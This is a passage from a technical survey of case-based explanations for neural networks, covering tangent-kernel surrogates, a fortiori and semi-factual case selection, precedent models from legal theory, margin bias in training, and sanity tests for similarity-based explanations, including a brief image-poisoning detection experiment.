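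The formulas show how the changes made in training on each case added up to the network's present output. A case's term in the sum still differs from its influence, because removing the case would also change the other cases' terms.

The formulas may also help predict where a network will fail. Domingos suggests that networks are unreliable on inputs far from their training data because kernel machines are. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found that the tangent kernel helps explain a network's predictions in simple tasks. In more complex tasks, according to Guo and colleagues' summary, networks failed on inputs that differed greatly from the training set. This is evidence that networks depend heavily on their training data, as expected, but they could do so without looking up any of it when they decide.

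### Surrogates built from the tangent kernel

A more modest claim is that a kernel machine with fixed coefficients gives nearly the same outputs as the network. The kernel machine is then a surrogate, a simpler model explained in place of the network. Engel, Wang and colleagues built such surrogates and measured how closely they matched the network in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks via Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023).

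Engel and colleagues' kernel uses only the finished network. For two inputs, they compute the tangent kernel for each class, add up the results and divide by the lengths of the two inputs' gradients. Every input then has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself. This removes the oddity in the loan example, where the applicant at 5.4 now has a similarity of 0.9999 to case 5 and 0.997 to case 9. The surrogate's score for a class is a weighted sum of the query's similarities to all the training cases, plus a constant. They fit the weights to the same labelled cases that trained the network, so the surrogate learns the task again with the network's measure of similarity, without using the network's answers.

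Earlier researchers had judged such surrogates by their accuracy on test data. Engel and colleagues consider this inadequate because, as with wrapper boxes, two models can be similarly accurate and still disagree on individual inputs. They also distrust the ordinary correlation that Yeh and colleagues reported. When nearly all probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they were in that check, a high correlation may reflect little more than the two models usually picking the same class.

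Instead, they use Kendall's rank correlation to check whether the network and the surrogate put pairs of test inputs in the same order, ranked by the probability each model gives to the correct class. A value of 1 means the two models always agree on the order, and 0 means their rankings have no relationship. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.7 means the models agree on 85% of pairs.

Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. The next table compares several kernels on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and on the language model BERT, which judged whether sentences were grammatical. The accuracy columns give the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points.

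| Kernel | ResNet18: rank correlation | ResNet18: accuracy | BERT: rank correlation | BERT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised tangent kernel | 0.776 | -0.30 | 0.809 | +0.1 |
| The same, with compressed gradients | 0.737 | -0.20 | 0.800 | +0.1 |
| Tangent kernel without normalisation | 0.658 | -0.52 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Cheaper approximation, with compressed gradients | 0.407 | -0.30 | 0.72 | +0.5 |
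| Embeddings from several layers | 0.768 | -0.32 | 0.65 | -0.3 |
| Last-layer embeddings | 0.630 | -0.20 | 0.52 | -0.1 |

The accuracy figures barely differ, while the rank correlations range from 0.41 to 0.81. This supports the objection to judging surrogates by accuracy. The kernel in the last row, which representer points also use, is among the weaker ones on both networks. The normalised tangent kernel did best on both but took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18, compared with about 1.1 hours for the version with compressed gradients.

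Engel and colleagues call these values evidence of high faithfulness, but the values only show faithfulness to the network's outputs. Even a perfect rank correlation would not guarantee the same decisions. A surrogate that always returned the loan line's output minus 0.3 would rank all applicants in the same order as the line but refuse the one at 5.4, whose output would drop from 0.22 to -0.08. Engel and colleagues accept such shifts because another function can convert one set of outputs into the other.

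In a different test, the researchers put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to one chosen class, so that the trained network would assign any picture with the square to that class. They flagged a test picture as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training pictures had the square. Measuring similarity with the normalised tangent kernel caught every tampered picture with almost no false alarms. Measuring it with last-layer embeddings caught about half, and fewer than 2% of the flagged pictures had been tampered with. A kernel that covers the whole network may therefore work much better than last-layer embeddings for finding the source of a network's bad behaviour.

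The most important finding for explanations is that the sum spreads its weight thinly over many training cases. Engel and colleagues never saw a small number of cases dominate an output. The highest-ranked pictures contributed little compared with the bulk of the data, so the researchers warn that showing only those pictures can mislead. They attribute the even spread to the normalisation. This suggests that the spread comes partly from the choice of kernel, and that a different kernel might make the same network seem to rely on fewer cases.

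### Supporting and opposing cases

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* when a sum over cases counts as case-based. They take their standard from case-based decision theory, in which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler describe a decision-maker who rates each action by its results in past cases and gives more weight to the more relevant cases. The weights can't be negative, because a case can at worst be irrelevant.

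To obtain a sum, Yan and colleagues take a trained network's embedding and fit a separate linear model to it for each action. This model predicts the return, a number that says how well the action would have turned out in each training case. Its score for action a is

α₁(x)r₁(a) + α₂(x)r₂(a) + … + αₙ(x)rₙ(a),

where rᵢ(a) is the return of the action in case i. The coefficients αᵢ(x) depend on the query and the embedding but are the same for all actions. In the loan example, with (1, x) as the embedding, they are exactly the weights hᵢ(x) in the first table. The sum is exact for the fitted linear model. The network scores the actions with its own last layer, which may give different numbers.

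Suppose that, for a given query, the fitted model's score for every action is within ε of the network's score. If the best fitted score is more than 2ε above the second best, both models provably choose the same action, because the network's score is at most ε lower for the best action and at most ε higher for any other.

Yan and colleagues tested this on three tasks with inputs from real data: bidding in an electricity market, approving applications using census records, and adjusting credit for card holders. They constructed the returns themselves, so the tasks are partly artificial.

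| Task | Same decision | Decisions guaranteed by the theorem | Same decision when not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Census records | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Card holders | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The fitted model thus closely reproduces the network's choices on these tasks. However, its coefficients could not serve as relevance weights, because some were negative for each of 250 bidding inputs. On average, about 44% of the coefficients for an input were negative.

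Setting the negative coefficients to zero would satisfy the condition but might change the scores. Yan and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the change, and its median was 39 times the range of the fitted scores. The actual change could be far smaller, but the limit is too high to show that it is small.

With one feature and six cases, negative weights can fairly be read as reasoning by contrast. An applicant at 10 is so unlike the one refused at 1 that the refusal counts in her favour. But there is no obvious way to check this reading for thousands of cases in an embedding whose entries have no known meaning.

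Agreement on decisions can be weak evidence that a network works like a case-based rule. For the bidding task, Yan and colleagues wrote a rule that looks up the 50 most similar training cases and averages their returns with non-negative weights. It chose the same bid as the network for 95.9% of inputs, but for the aggressive bid, the correlation between the rule's scores and the network's was only 0.112. An auditor who looked only at the chosen bids might have concluded that the network worked like the rule.

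In another experiment, the correct answers did come from cases. A rule with 20 stored cases and non-negative weights generated the data, and a network learned from 500 examples of the rule's output. The fitted scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the rule's scores, but every query had at least one negative coefficient. The individual contributions had a correlation of only 0.60 with a reference that weighted the 500 examples by their closeness to the query. Three rival methods had correlations near zero, but the reference multiplies relevance by return, as Yan and colleagues' sum does.

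The list of leading cases was also less stable than the decisions. Halfway through training, the fitted model and the network agreed on 98.5% of decisions, but the set of 30 cases with the largest coefficients still changed considerably before training ended. Removing the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitting the linear model hardly changed the winning action's lead.

One bidding decision shows why a short list of cases is a poor summary of such a sum. The network scored the low bid at 13.9 and the medium bid at 7.4. The fitted model gave 14.1 and 6.1, a lead of 8.0 for the low bid. Yan and colleagues list three cases that support the low bid, contributing between 0.11 and 0.12 each, and three that oppose it, contributing between -0.29 and -0.40 each. Together the six favour the medium bid by 0.70, so a trader who saw only them would have expected the network to choose differently.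 The remaining cases, more than 13,000, favour the low bid by 8.7.

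## Choosing cases near the decision boundary

Suppose the bank in the loan example grants a loan to an applicant who scores 8.6. The nearest case is the loan granted at 9, but it does little to support this decision because that borrower had a better score. The loan granted at 5 is much less similar but more convincing, since if 5 was good enough, 8.6 must be too. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument. An a fortiori case has the same outcome as the query but a weaker claim to it, so it lies between the query and the decision boundary.

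In *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) proposed explaining a prediction with cases that lie between the query and the decision boundary. They observed that the nearest case may not be the best explanation, and that cases closer to the boundary are more convincing. Their claim is about plausibility, but readers might also learn something about the model from such cases, because they suggest roughly where its decision would change. This depends on whether the model's boundary actually runs where the cases suggest.

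### Scoring cases by how well they argue

Doyle and colleagues' method first predicts the query's outcome by a weighted vote of the nearest cases. It then calculates a utility for every case with that outcome and shows the case with the highest. The utility is a weighted average of one number per feature, and an expert supplies these numbers as curves. Cummins and Bridge describe a curve for alcohol consumed that applies when the system has classed a drinker as over the limit. It gives high values to people who drank less than she did but were still over the limit, and low values to people who drank more. The curve also falls gently as the amounts move far apart, so the most extreme case doesn't automatically get the highest value. For drinkers under the limit, another curve gives higher values to people who drank more.

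For eight of nine test queries, an expert preferred the case with the highest utility to the nearest case. The exception was a query identical to its nearest case. This is what one would expect if the idea is right, but it comes from very few judgments.

The method mainly takes up the experts' time, because each combination of feature and outcome needs its own curve. Five features and two outcomes, for example, need ten curves. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reports that the researchers in one user study had to redefine their measures halfway through to match what the users found convincing. The method is therefore designed around its audience, and the curves do not depend on how the model reached its prediction.

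Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes a system that adds a short text to each case. The text can also point out ways in which the case does not support the decision. A hospital in Bakersfield, California, used the system for children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system for the same disease that also gives a confidence estimate for its recommendation. This estimate is useful because a persuasive case can make an uncertain decision look safe.

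### KLEOR and the nearest unlike neighbour

Cummins and Bridge wanted to find a fortiori cases without asking experts for curves. Their method, KLEOR, uses only the system's existing similarity measure. It first finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the case most similar to the query among those with a different outcome. The decision boundary should lie between the query and this neighbour, so a case that has the query's outcome and is close to the unlike neighbour should also be close to the boundary.

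All three variants of KLEOR consider only cases with the query's outcome and choose the eligible case most similar to the unlike neighbour.

| Variant | Which cases are eligible |
|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | All cases with the query's outcome |
| Global-Sim | Those that are closer to the query overall than the unlike neighbour is |
| Attr-Sim | Those that are closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is on the largest number of features |

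When cases with the same outcome form several separate groups, Sim-Miss might pick a case from a group on the far side of the unlike neighbour. Global-Sim addresses this problem. High similarity on one or two features can also hide the fact that the other features don't lie between the query and the unlike neighbour, and Attr-Sim addresses that.

For the applicant at 8.6, the nearest unlike neighbour is the refusal at 3. The granted case closest to that refusal is the one at 5, so all three variants show case 5, as intended. But they check how far a case is from the query without checking its direction. One-nearest-neighbour also grants a loan at 4.5, where the nearest refusal is again the one at 3. Every variant returns case 5 here too, because it is the granted case closest to that refusal and is closer to 4.5 than the refusal is. Yet a loan at 5 is no a fortiori argument for a loan at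 4.5. Cummins and Bridge write that, for numerical features, the Attr-Sim condition puts the case's value between those of the query and the unlike neighbour. In this example, case 5 meets the condition but is on the opposite side of the query from the refusal, so someone using KLEOR should test the direction separately.

When several cases vote, a stray refusal can lie among granted cases, on the query's side of the boundary. KLEOR therefore accepts a neighbour with a different outcome only if it is farther than the query is from the nearest case with the query's outcome. This excludes strays that lie between the query and that case.

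Cummins and Bridge tested the method on records of 127 people whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs. In each run, they stored 85 of the records and used the other 42 as queries. Sim-Miss found no suitable case for 20% of the queries, Attr-Sim for 24% and Global-Sim for 41%, compared with 5% for the utility method. When a system found none, it used the nearest case with the same outcome as the query.

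Thirty staff and students then chose which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction. Each person compared every pair of methods once.

| Pair of methods | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss and utility | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Global-Sim and utility | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Attr-Sim and utility | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Global-Sim | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Attr-Sim and Global-Sim | 21 | 7 | 2 |
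| Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim | 14 | 14 | 2 |

KLEOR clearly beat the utility method, though Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that better curves might have changed the result. Sixteen of the participants had already heard of marginal cases, but their preferences were much like those of the other fourteen. The study never compared KLEOR with simply showing the nearest case, so it doesn't establish that people prefer a fortiori cases to similar ones. It also included only correct predictions. A case that makes a correct answer more convincing may do the same for a wrong one, as happened with similar cases in the twin-system experiments.

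KLEOR also risks choosing a mislabelled case, because it selects cases at the edge of a group and mislabelled cases often sit there or beyond. If a clerk had recorded a refusal at 3.5 as a loan, KLEOR would show the applicant at 8.6 that case instead of the genuine loan at 5. Cummins and Bridge suggest choosing a less extreme case among the eligible ones to reduce this risk.

### "Even if" explanations

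A semi-factual is a change to the query that leaves the outcome the same, usually expressed with "even if". For example, the bank could tell the applicant who scored 8.6 that she would have received the loan even if her score had been 5. Aryal and Keane trace semi-factuals in AI back to work by Doyle and colleagues and to work on KLEOR, neither of which used the term.

Definitions of semi-factuals often emphasise distance from the query, which can favour cases farther from the decision boundary. Poché and colleagues define the semi-factual as the farthest case that gets the same prediction. For the applicant at 5.4, this is the loan granted at 9. It is true that she would also have received the loan with a much better score, but knowing this doesn't help her.

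Aryal and Keane proposed a simple rule called Most Distant Neighbour as a benchmark. It takes each feature in turn and separates the cases with the query's outcome into those with higher and lower values of that feature. Within each group, it gives a case the score

(features equal to the query's) / (all features) + (difference on the chosen feature) / (largest such difference in the group).

The case with the highest score across all features and groups becomes the explanation. The first term favours cases that otherwise resemble the query, and the second favours a large change in one feature. If only identical values count as equal, cases 5 and 9 both score 1 for the applicant at 5.4, because each is the most distant in its group. The rule doesn't account for which direction makes a loan less likely.

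An earlier method, described in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham, 2009), does take account of a boundary. It fits a logistic regression to cases around the query. Among the neighbours with the query's outcome, it then chooses the one to which the regression gives the lowest probability of that outcome. This boundary belongs to the regression, a surrogate, and a neural network's boundary may be in a different place. Aryal and Keane report that users found these explanations more satisfying than ordinary nearest cases and were more confident in them.

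On seven datasets, Most Distant Neighbour generally found the cases farthest from the query, and KLEOR found cases closer to the nearest unlike neighbour, as expected, since each method optimises the quantity on which it did well. On three of the datasets, every case that Most Distant Neighbour chose differed from the query in more than three features, which makes it hard to say "even if" about any one feature. Aryal and Keane (2024) later compared eight methods in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* and concluded that finding the best semi-factuals does not require an unlike neighbour or another input with the opposite outcome as a guide.

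Some newer methods create an artificial example instead of retrieving a case. Keane and colleagues describe one called PIECE, which works with a network that classifies images. PIECE finds features of the query that would be unusual in a rival class and changes them step by step to values that are normal for that class. The last version that the network still assigns to the original class is the semi-factual, and a second network turns it into a picture. Unlike KLEOR, PIECE uses the network's own decisions to find the boundary. But the picture does not show a real past event, so it lacks the main attraction of a case.

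### What people take from "even if"

An "even if" explanation can change what people think causes an outcome. Aryal and Keane describe experiments by the psychologists Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne in which people were told about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People judged his choice of dessert to be less of a cause when told he would have reacted even if he had chosen a banana split, and more of a cause when told he would have been fine if he had chosen differently.

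This can mislead a loan applicant. Someone with a score of 8.6 who learns that 5 would also have been enough may conclude that credit scores hardly matter to the bank, even though the bank in the loan example decides on credit score alone.

Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, try to prevent such misunderstandings by naming another feature that keeps the outcome the same. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and receives a loan of $20,000. According to the explanation, he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair. Their method searches for plausible inputs that change one feature as much as possible, and the others as little as possible, without changing the prediction. It then creates ten inputs between the original input and each of these candidates, and calculates each feature's contribution to the prediction at every step. It keeps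 the candidate for which the changed feature's contribution falls most consistently, and names the feature whose contribution rises most consistently.

This seesaw pattern had appeared in 89% of about 10,000 good semi-factuals from older methods. The contributions are a form of Shapley value, though, and full Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If one contribution falls while the output barely changes, at least one other has to rise. The method uses only the part of each contribution that excludes interactions between features, so this arithmetic doesn't guarantee the pattern, but it makes the 89% less surprising.

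In one study, 15 people each saw 32 loan decisions. They preferred the explanation with the additional feature 69% of the time for granted loans and 80% for refused ones. The reported significance test counts each of the 240 choices per outcome separately, although choices by the same person are unlikely to be independent. A second group of 15 preferred semi-factuals with a strong seesaw pattern to those with a weak one by similar margins, even without seeing the additional feature. But the strong ones also changed the main feature more, so people may simply have preferred the larger change. Neither study tested whether the explanations improved participants' understanding of the model.

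### Precedents that force an outcome

The philosopher John Horty's result model, from legal theory, is a stricter version of the a fortiori argument. It describes a court case by its factors, each of which favours the plaintiff or the defendant. If the plaintiff won a precedent case, the plaintiff must also win any new case that has at least the same factors for the plaintiff and no additional factors for the defendant. The same holds with the parties reversed.

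*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses trade secrets as an example. In one precedent, the plaintiff won. Two facts favored the plaintiff, who had taken measures to protect the secret, which the defendant had obtained by deception. Two others favored the defendant, since the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. If a new case has the same factors except that the plaintiff disclosed nothing, the plaintiff must win again, because the new claim is stronger. The precedent doesn't settle a case in which the defendant bribed an employee to learn about a product that anyone could have reverse-engineered.

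In *A Top-Level Model of Case-Based Argumentation for Explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) apply such reasoning to machine learning by treating the training data as precedents. They also allow features that come in degrees, such as a credit score, if higher values always favour the same outcome. They aim to justify a model's output with precedents, not to reconstruct how the model produced it.

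In the loan example, the loan granted at a score of 5 forces a loan for everyone with a higher score, and the refusal at 3 forces a refusal for everyone with a lower one. The other four cases add no further constraints. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), which applies the theory to real data, uses the term "landmark" for a case whose outcome no other case forces. The landmarks here are the cases at 3 and 5. For scores between them, the precedents permit either decision.

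All of this requires each feature to always favor the same side. Liu and colleagues express this as a two-way monotonicity condition, under which a classifier that decides for one side must still do so when that side gains factors or the other side loses some. They prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when there is a classifier that meets this condition, covers every possible combination of factors, and agrees with every precedent.

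A neural network need not meet the condition, even if its training data are consistent. In reality, too, some features don't always affect the outcome in the same direction. In Nugent and Cunningham's drinking example, blood alcohol rises for a while after drinking stops and then falls, so more time since the last drink can make someone either more or less likely to be over the limit. Showing a driver that someone who stopped drinking earlier was still over the limit is therefore a valid a fortiori argument only for the period when blood alcohol is falling.

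When the condition holds, the precedents can justify a decision, but they justify it equally well for every model consistent with them, including any model that grants loans above a fixed score between 3 and 5.

### Where the model's boundary lies

One-nearest-neighbour and the fitted line are two such models. Both have a decision boundary between cases 3 and 5, but it is at 4 for one-nearest-neighbour and at 4.67 for the line. A reader who saw only those two cases could not tell which model had made the decision.

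If the bank deletes the loans at 8 and 9 and rebuilds both models, the nearest-neighbour boundary stays at 4, because it is still halfway between 3 and 5. The line becomes steeper, and its boundary moves to 3.72. Cases far from the boundary therefore helped determine where the line crossed zero, as their large weights in the sum over cases would suggest.

A support vector machine behaves more like one-nearest-neighbour in this respect. It is a fitted model that, in its simplest form, uses the flat boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between the two outcomes. The cases on the edge of the gap are its support vectors. In the loan example, these are cases 3 and 5, and the boundary is at 4. Retraining without the other cases would give the same boundary, so the support vectors fully determine it, even though the finished model can store only a slope and an intercept.

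With more features, both kinds of model usually need more than two boundary cases. A nearest-neighbour boundary needs a different pair for each of its straight pieces, and a support vector machine may have hundreds of support vectors. The pair that KLEOR finds for one query then covers only a small part of the boundary. Cummins and Bridge concede that their explanations may not be faithful even to a case-based classifier, because the cases KLEOR shows can differ from those used to classify the query. They consider this a minor loss, but it could be much greater for a network that doesn't use cases to classify.

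### Why long training can favour boundary cases

Training can move the decision boundaries of other models towards that of a support vector machine. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved this for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their theorem assumes that some linear model classifies every training case correctly, that training uses gradient descent with small enough steps, and that nothing penalises large weights. The loss must also keep falling as the score for the correct outcome rises, but by rapidly shrinking amounts, as the logistic loss does.

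Suppose the bank trains a slope and an intercept with the logistic loss, starting both at zero. The first step makes the slope positive but leaves the intercept at zero, because the three grants and three refusals cancel out. The model then grants a loan to everyone with a positive score. Further training moves the boundary. Once the slope reaches 3, the output for case 8 is 9 higher than for case 5, and case 8 changes the model several thousand times less than case 5 does. Eventually, cases 3 and 5 account for almost all of each update, and the boundary approaches 4.

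Distant cases continue to affect the least-squares line, however long the training lasts. At a score of 9, the line's output is 1.3, which is 0.3 above the target of 1. Squared error penalizes that difference, so case 9 still affects the fit even though the line classifies it correctly. Whether distant cases stop mattering depends on the choice of loss.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) extended the idea to some deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no added constants after the first layer. The result applies once training has classified every case correctly and reached a low loss, provided that the loss function is suitable, the training steps are small enough, and there is no penalty on the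 weights. The weights then tend towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. In such a solution, the weights are a sum of contributions from only the cases with the smallest margin.

This is the best theoretical reason to think that boundary cases matter especially to an ordinary network, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the result for support vector machines does. The margin in the theorem is the network's output relative to the size of its weights, so the relevant cases may not be the ones nearest the boundary in feature or embedding distance. Many different networks can also satisfy the first-order conditions, including some that don't have the largest margin. The boundary cases therefore don't determine a unique network, and retraining on them alone could produce a different one.

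Real networks often violate these assumptions. Many have bias terms in later layers, developers commonly penalise large weights, and training stops after a limited time. Even in the linear case, the error in direction shrinks in proportion to the inverse of the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves the error. A network that still misclassifies some of its training cases has no positive margin.

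Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, relaxed one of these assumptions and proved similar results for networks that are only approximately homogeneous. These include some networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The results apply only once training has reached a sufficiently small loss, and they still describe a limit. They don't establish that a particular bank's network has come close to that limit.

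### Walking from the query to the case

A bank can check directly whether a case gives a fair idea of its network's decision boundary. It starts from the query and moves the features step by step towards the case it plans to show, then on towards the nearest unlike neighbour, recording the network's decision at each step. If the decision changes between two steps, the bank tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats until the interval is small enough.

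For the applicant at 5.4, the path leads to the loan at 5 and then to the refusal at 3. The line grants a loan at both 5.4 and 5, so the loan at 5 is at least on the correct side. Repeatedly halving the whole path from 5.4 to 3 tests scores of 4.2 (refused), 4.8 (granted), 4.5 (refused) and 4.65 (refused), and closes in on 4.67. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.003 wide. The same search with one-nearest-neighbour closes in on 4.

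The bank can then compare these points with the boundary a reader would infer from the cases. A reader who assumes that the boundary is midway between the two cases would expect the applicant to have 1.4 points to spare. This is correct for one-nearest-neighbour, but under the line she has only 0.73. If the decision had changed before the path reached case 5 and not changed back, the network would have refused the borrower whom the bank cited in support of a loan. Repeating the check for many queries would show how often that happens and how far readers' guesses typically are from the point where the decision changes.

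The check tests only the network's outputs, so agreement wouldn't show that the network had used the case. But it locates the boundary. The bank could then state the boundary directly, as Dodge would prefer, and use the case as an illustration.

### Why many features make the check harder

With one feature, the boundary is a single point, so the path from 5.4 to 3 locates all of it. With two features, the boundary is a line or curve, and a path gives only one point on it. Determining a flat boundary generally takes as many suitably placed points as there are features, so a model that classifies 784-pixel digit images would need 784 crossings. A network's boundary is rarely flat, so even that many crossings would usually not determine it.

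A path also can't test features that its two ends share. If the applicant and the earlier borrower have the same income, every intermediate applicant has that income too. Two networks could then change their decisions at the same point on the path even if one ignores income and the other depends heavily on it.

The boundary may be much closer in another direction. Poché and colleagues describe adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change a model's answer. A photograph may be far from the boundary in the direction of its nearest unlike neighbour but very close to it in the direction of such a change. The distance to the crossing is therefore only an upper limit on the query's distance from the boundary.

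Intermediate inputs can also be unrealistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog is a double exposure, and the network's output for it may reveal little about how it classifies real animals. Categories such as a snack and a full meal have no midpoint. The bank could move between embeddings instead, but the midpoint may not be the embedding of any possible photograph. PIECE addresses this by using a second network to generate realistic pictures, so the result also depends on that network.

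Finally, suitable cases become scarce as the number of features grows. Suppose that the features are independent and that, on each one, a third of the cases have values between those of the query and the nearest unlike neighbour. With five features, one case in 243 lies between them on every feature, and with 20 features, about one in 3.5 billion does. Attr-Sim therefore selects a case that lies between them on as many features as possible. For a complex query, that case may be an a fortiori case on some features and a weaker argument than the nearest neighbour on others.

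## Testing an explanation without retraining the model

A bank can run several quick tests on its case-based explanations using only its trained network, its old files and some new applications. The tests can't prove that the explanations are faithful, but a failure can be reason enough to drop a method. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed three such tests and used them to compare 14 ways of choosing the most similar training case.

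### Swapping in an untrained network

The model randomisation test is a sensible first test. It replaces the trained network with one of the same design but with random weights, and checks whether the explanation method still chooses the same cases. If it does, the bank would have given the same explanations for a network that had learned nothing. Hanawa and colleagues took the idea from Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018 to test heatmaps of the important parts of an input.

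In the loan example, choosing the case with the nearest score fails this test. If we replace the fitted line, 0.3x - 1.4, with a random one, 0.7 - 0.2x, the model refuses the applicant at 5.4, but the case with the nearest score is still the loan granted at 5.

Hanawa and colleagues ranked all the training cases by their similarity to each query, once for each network, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which should be close to 0. They used two datasets each of images, texts and tables, with 500 queries per run. The distance between raw inputs gave a correlation of exactly 1 because it doesn't depend on the network. The distance between embeddings from all layers also failed, reaching 0.79 on handwritten digits. Measures based on gradients stayed close to 0.

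The distance between last-layer embeddings passed, but not convincingly. Its correlation was within the range expected by chance for only three of seven neural networks, and on one of the tables it was 0.62. A bank that uses this measure should therefore test it on its own network instead of relying on the published result.

Passing the test shows only that the choice of cases depends on the weights in some way. A method that picked a case using an arbitrary number computed from the weights would also pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this sensitivity necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct.

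A moderate correlation doesn't always mean that the measure is bad, either. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that scores computed on untrained networks still carried useful information about which training cases matter. A case's importance depends partly on the data and the network's design, which the trained and untrained networks share. However, Zhang and colleagues note that their evaluation method can't be used to judge scores for one particular trained network, which is what a bank has to explain.

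### Do the cases have the right class?

The identical-class test checks whether the most similar training case has the label that the network gave the query. A photograph of a dog is a poor explanation for the answer "cat", and Hanawa and colleagues worry that people shown such explanations will stop trusting the network even when it is right. They therefore present the test as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

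The identical-subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two groups, trained a network to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the case chosen as an explanation came from the same original class as the query. If cats and frogs were in the same group, a frog would be a bad explanation for a cat, even though both have the same label. They used only queries that the network had classified correctly.

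The table shows the average success rates for eight of the measures. Here a gradient lists how quickly the network's error on an input changes as each weight changes. The dot product of two vectors grows with their lengths, while their cosine depends only on their directions.

| Measure of similarity | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
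| Distance between last-layer embeddings | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance between embeddings from all layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Dot product of last-layer embeddings | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence functions, using the cosine | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

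The averages cover slightly different sets of models because logistic regression has no hidden layers to compare. This doesn't affect the main result, since the cosine of gradients scored at least 0.97 on the identical-class test for every model. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure for explanations based on similarity.

They attribute the low scores to vector length. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 1) and two cases have vectors (1, 1) and (10, 0). The query's dot product is 2 with the first case and 10 with the second, so the second ranks higher even though the first is identical to the query. In the experiments, a few training cases with extremely long gradients ranked first for many queries, whatever the query's class. Influence functions also contain a dot product and had the same problem.

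Using the cosine removes the effect of length but doesn't always solve the problem. For influence functions, it raised a small network's identical-class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on handwritten digits, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10 with a network of the same design.

Later work supports the explanation but changes what we should conclude from it. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that influence functions on the language model BERT kept returning the same training texts, on which the model had a large error. Normalising the gradients gave more varied results. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) repeated both class tests and added another, which changed some training labels and measured how well each method found them.

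| Dataset | Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Finding changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Influence functions | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 |
| Handwritten digits | Gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient similarity, compressed | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 |
| Either | Random choice | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

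On the digits, influence functions did no better than chance on the class tests but found nearly all the changed labels early, while gradient similarity did the reverse. Influence functions favor cases with large errors, which makes them worse at finding similar cases but useful for finding mistakes in the archive. They don't always fail the identical-class test, since they scored 0.835 on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that the method failed on the digits because that network had far fewer weights in its final layer.

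### The right label for the wrong reason

A method can pass the identical-class test without using the network. On handwritten digits, selecting the nearest case by raw pixel distance gave one with the network's label 93% of the time. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the test to texts used to train language models, checking whether a method retrieves safe texts for safe ones and harmful texts for harmful ones. GTE-Small, a general-purpose text embedding, did better than both attribution methods in the comparison.

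The high score of gradient cosine is partly built in as well. Suppose the bank fits a logistic model, which gives each applicant a probability p of receiving a loan. The gradient for a case with score x is

(p - y) × (1, x),

where y is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Whatever the model's weights are, p - y is negative for every loan and positive for every refusal. The cosine ignores the size of p - y but keeps its sign. A query has no recorded outcome, so the method uses the model's own answer as y.

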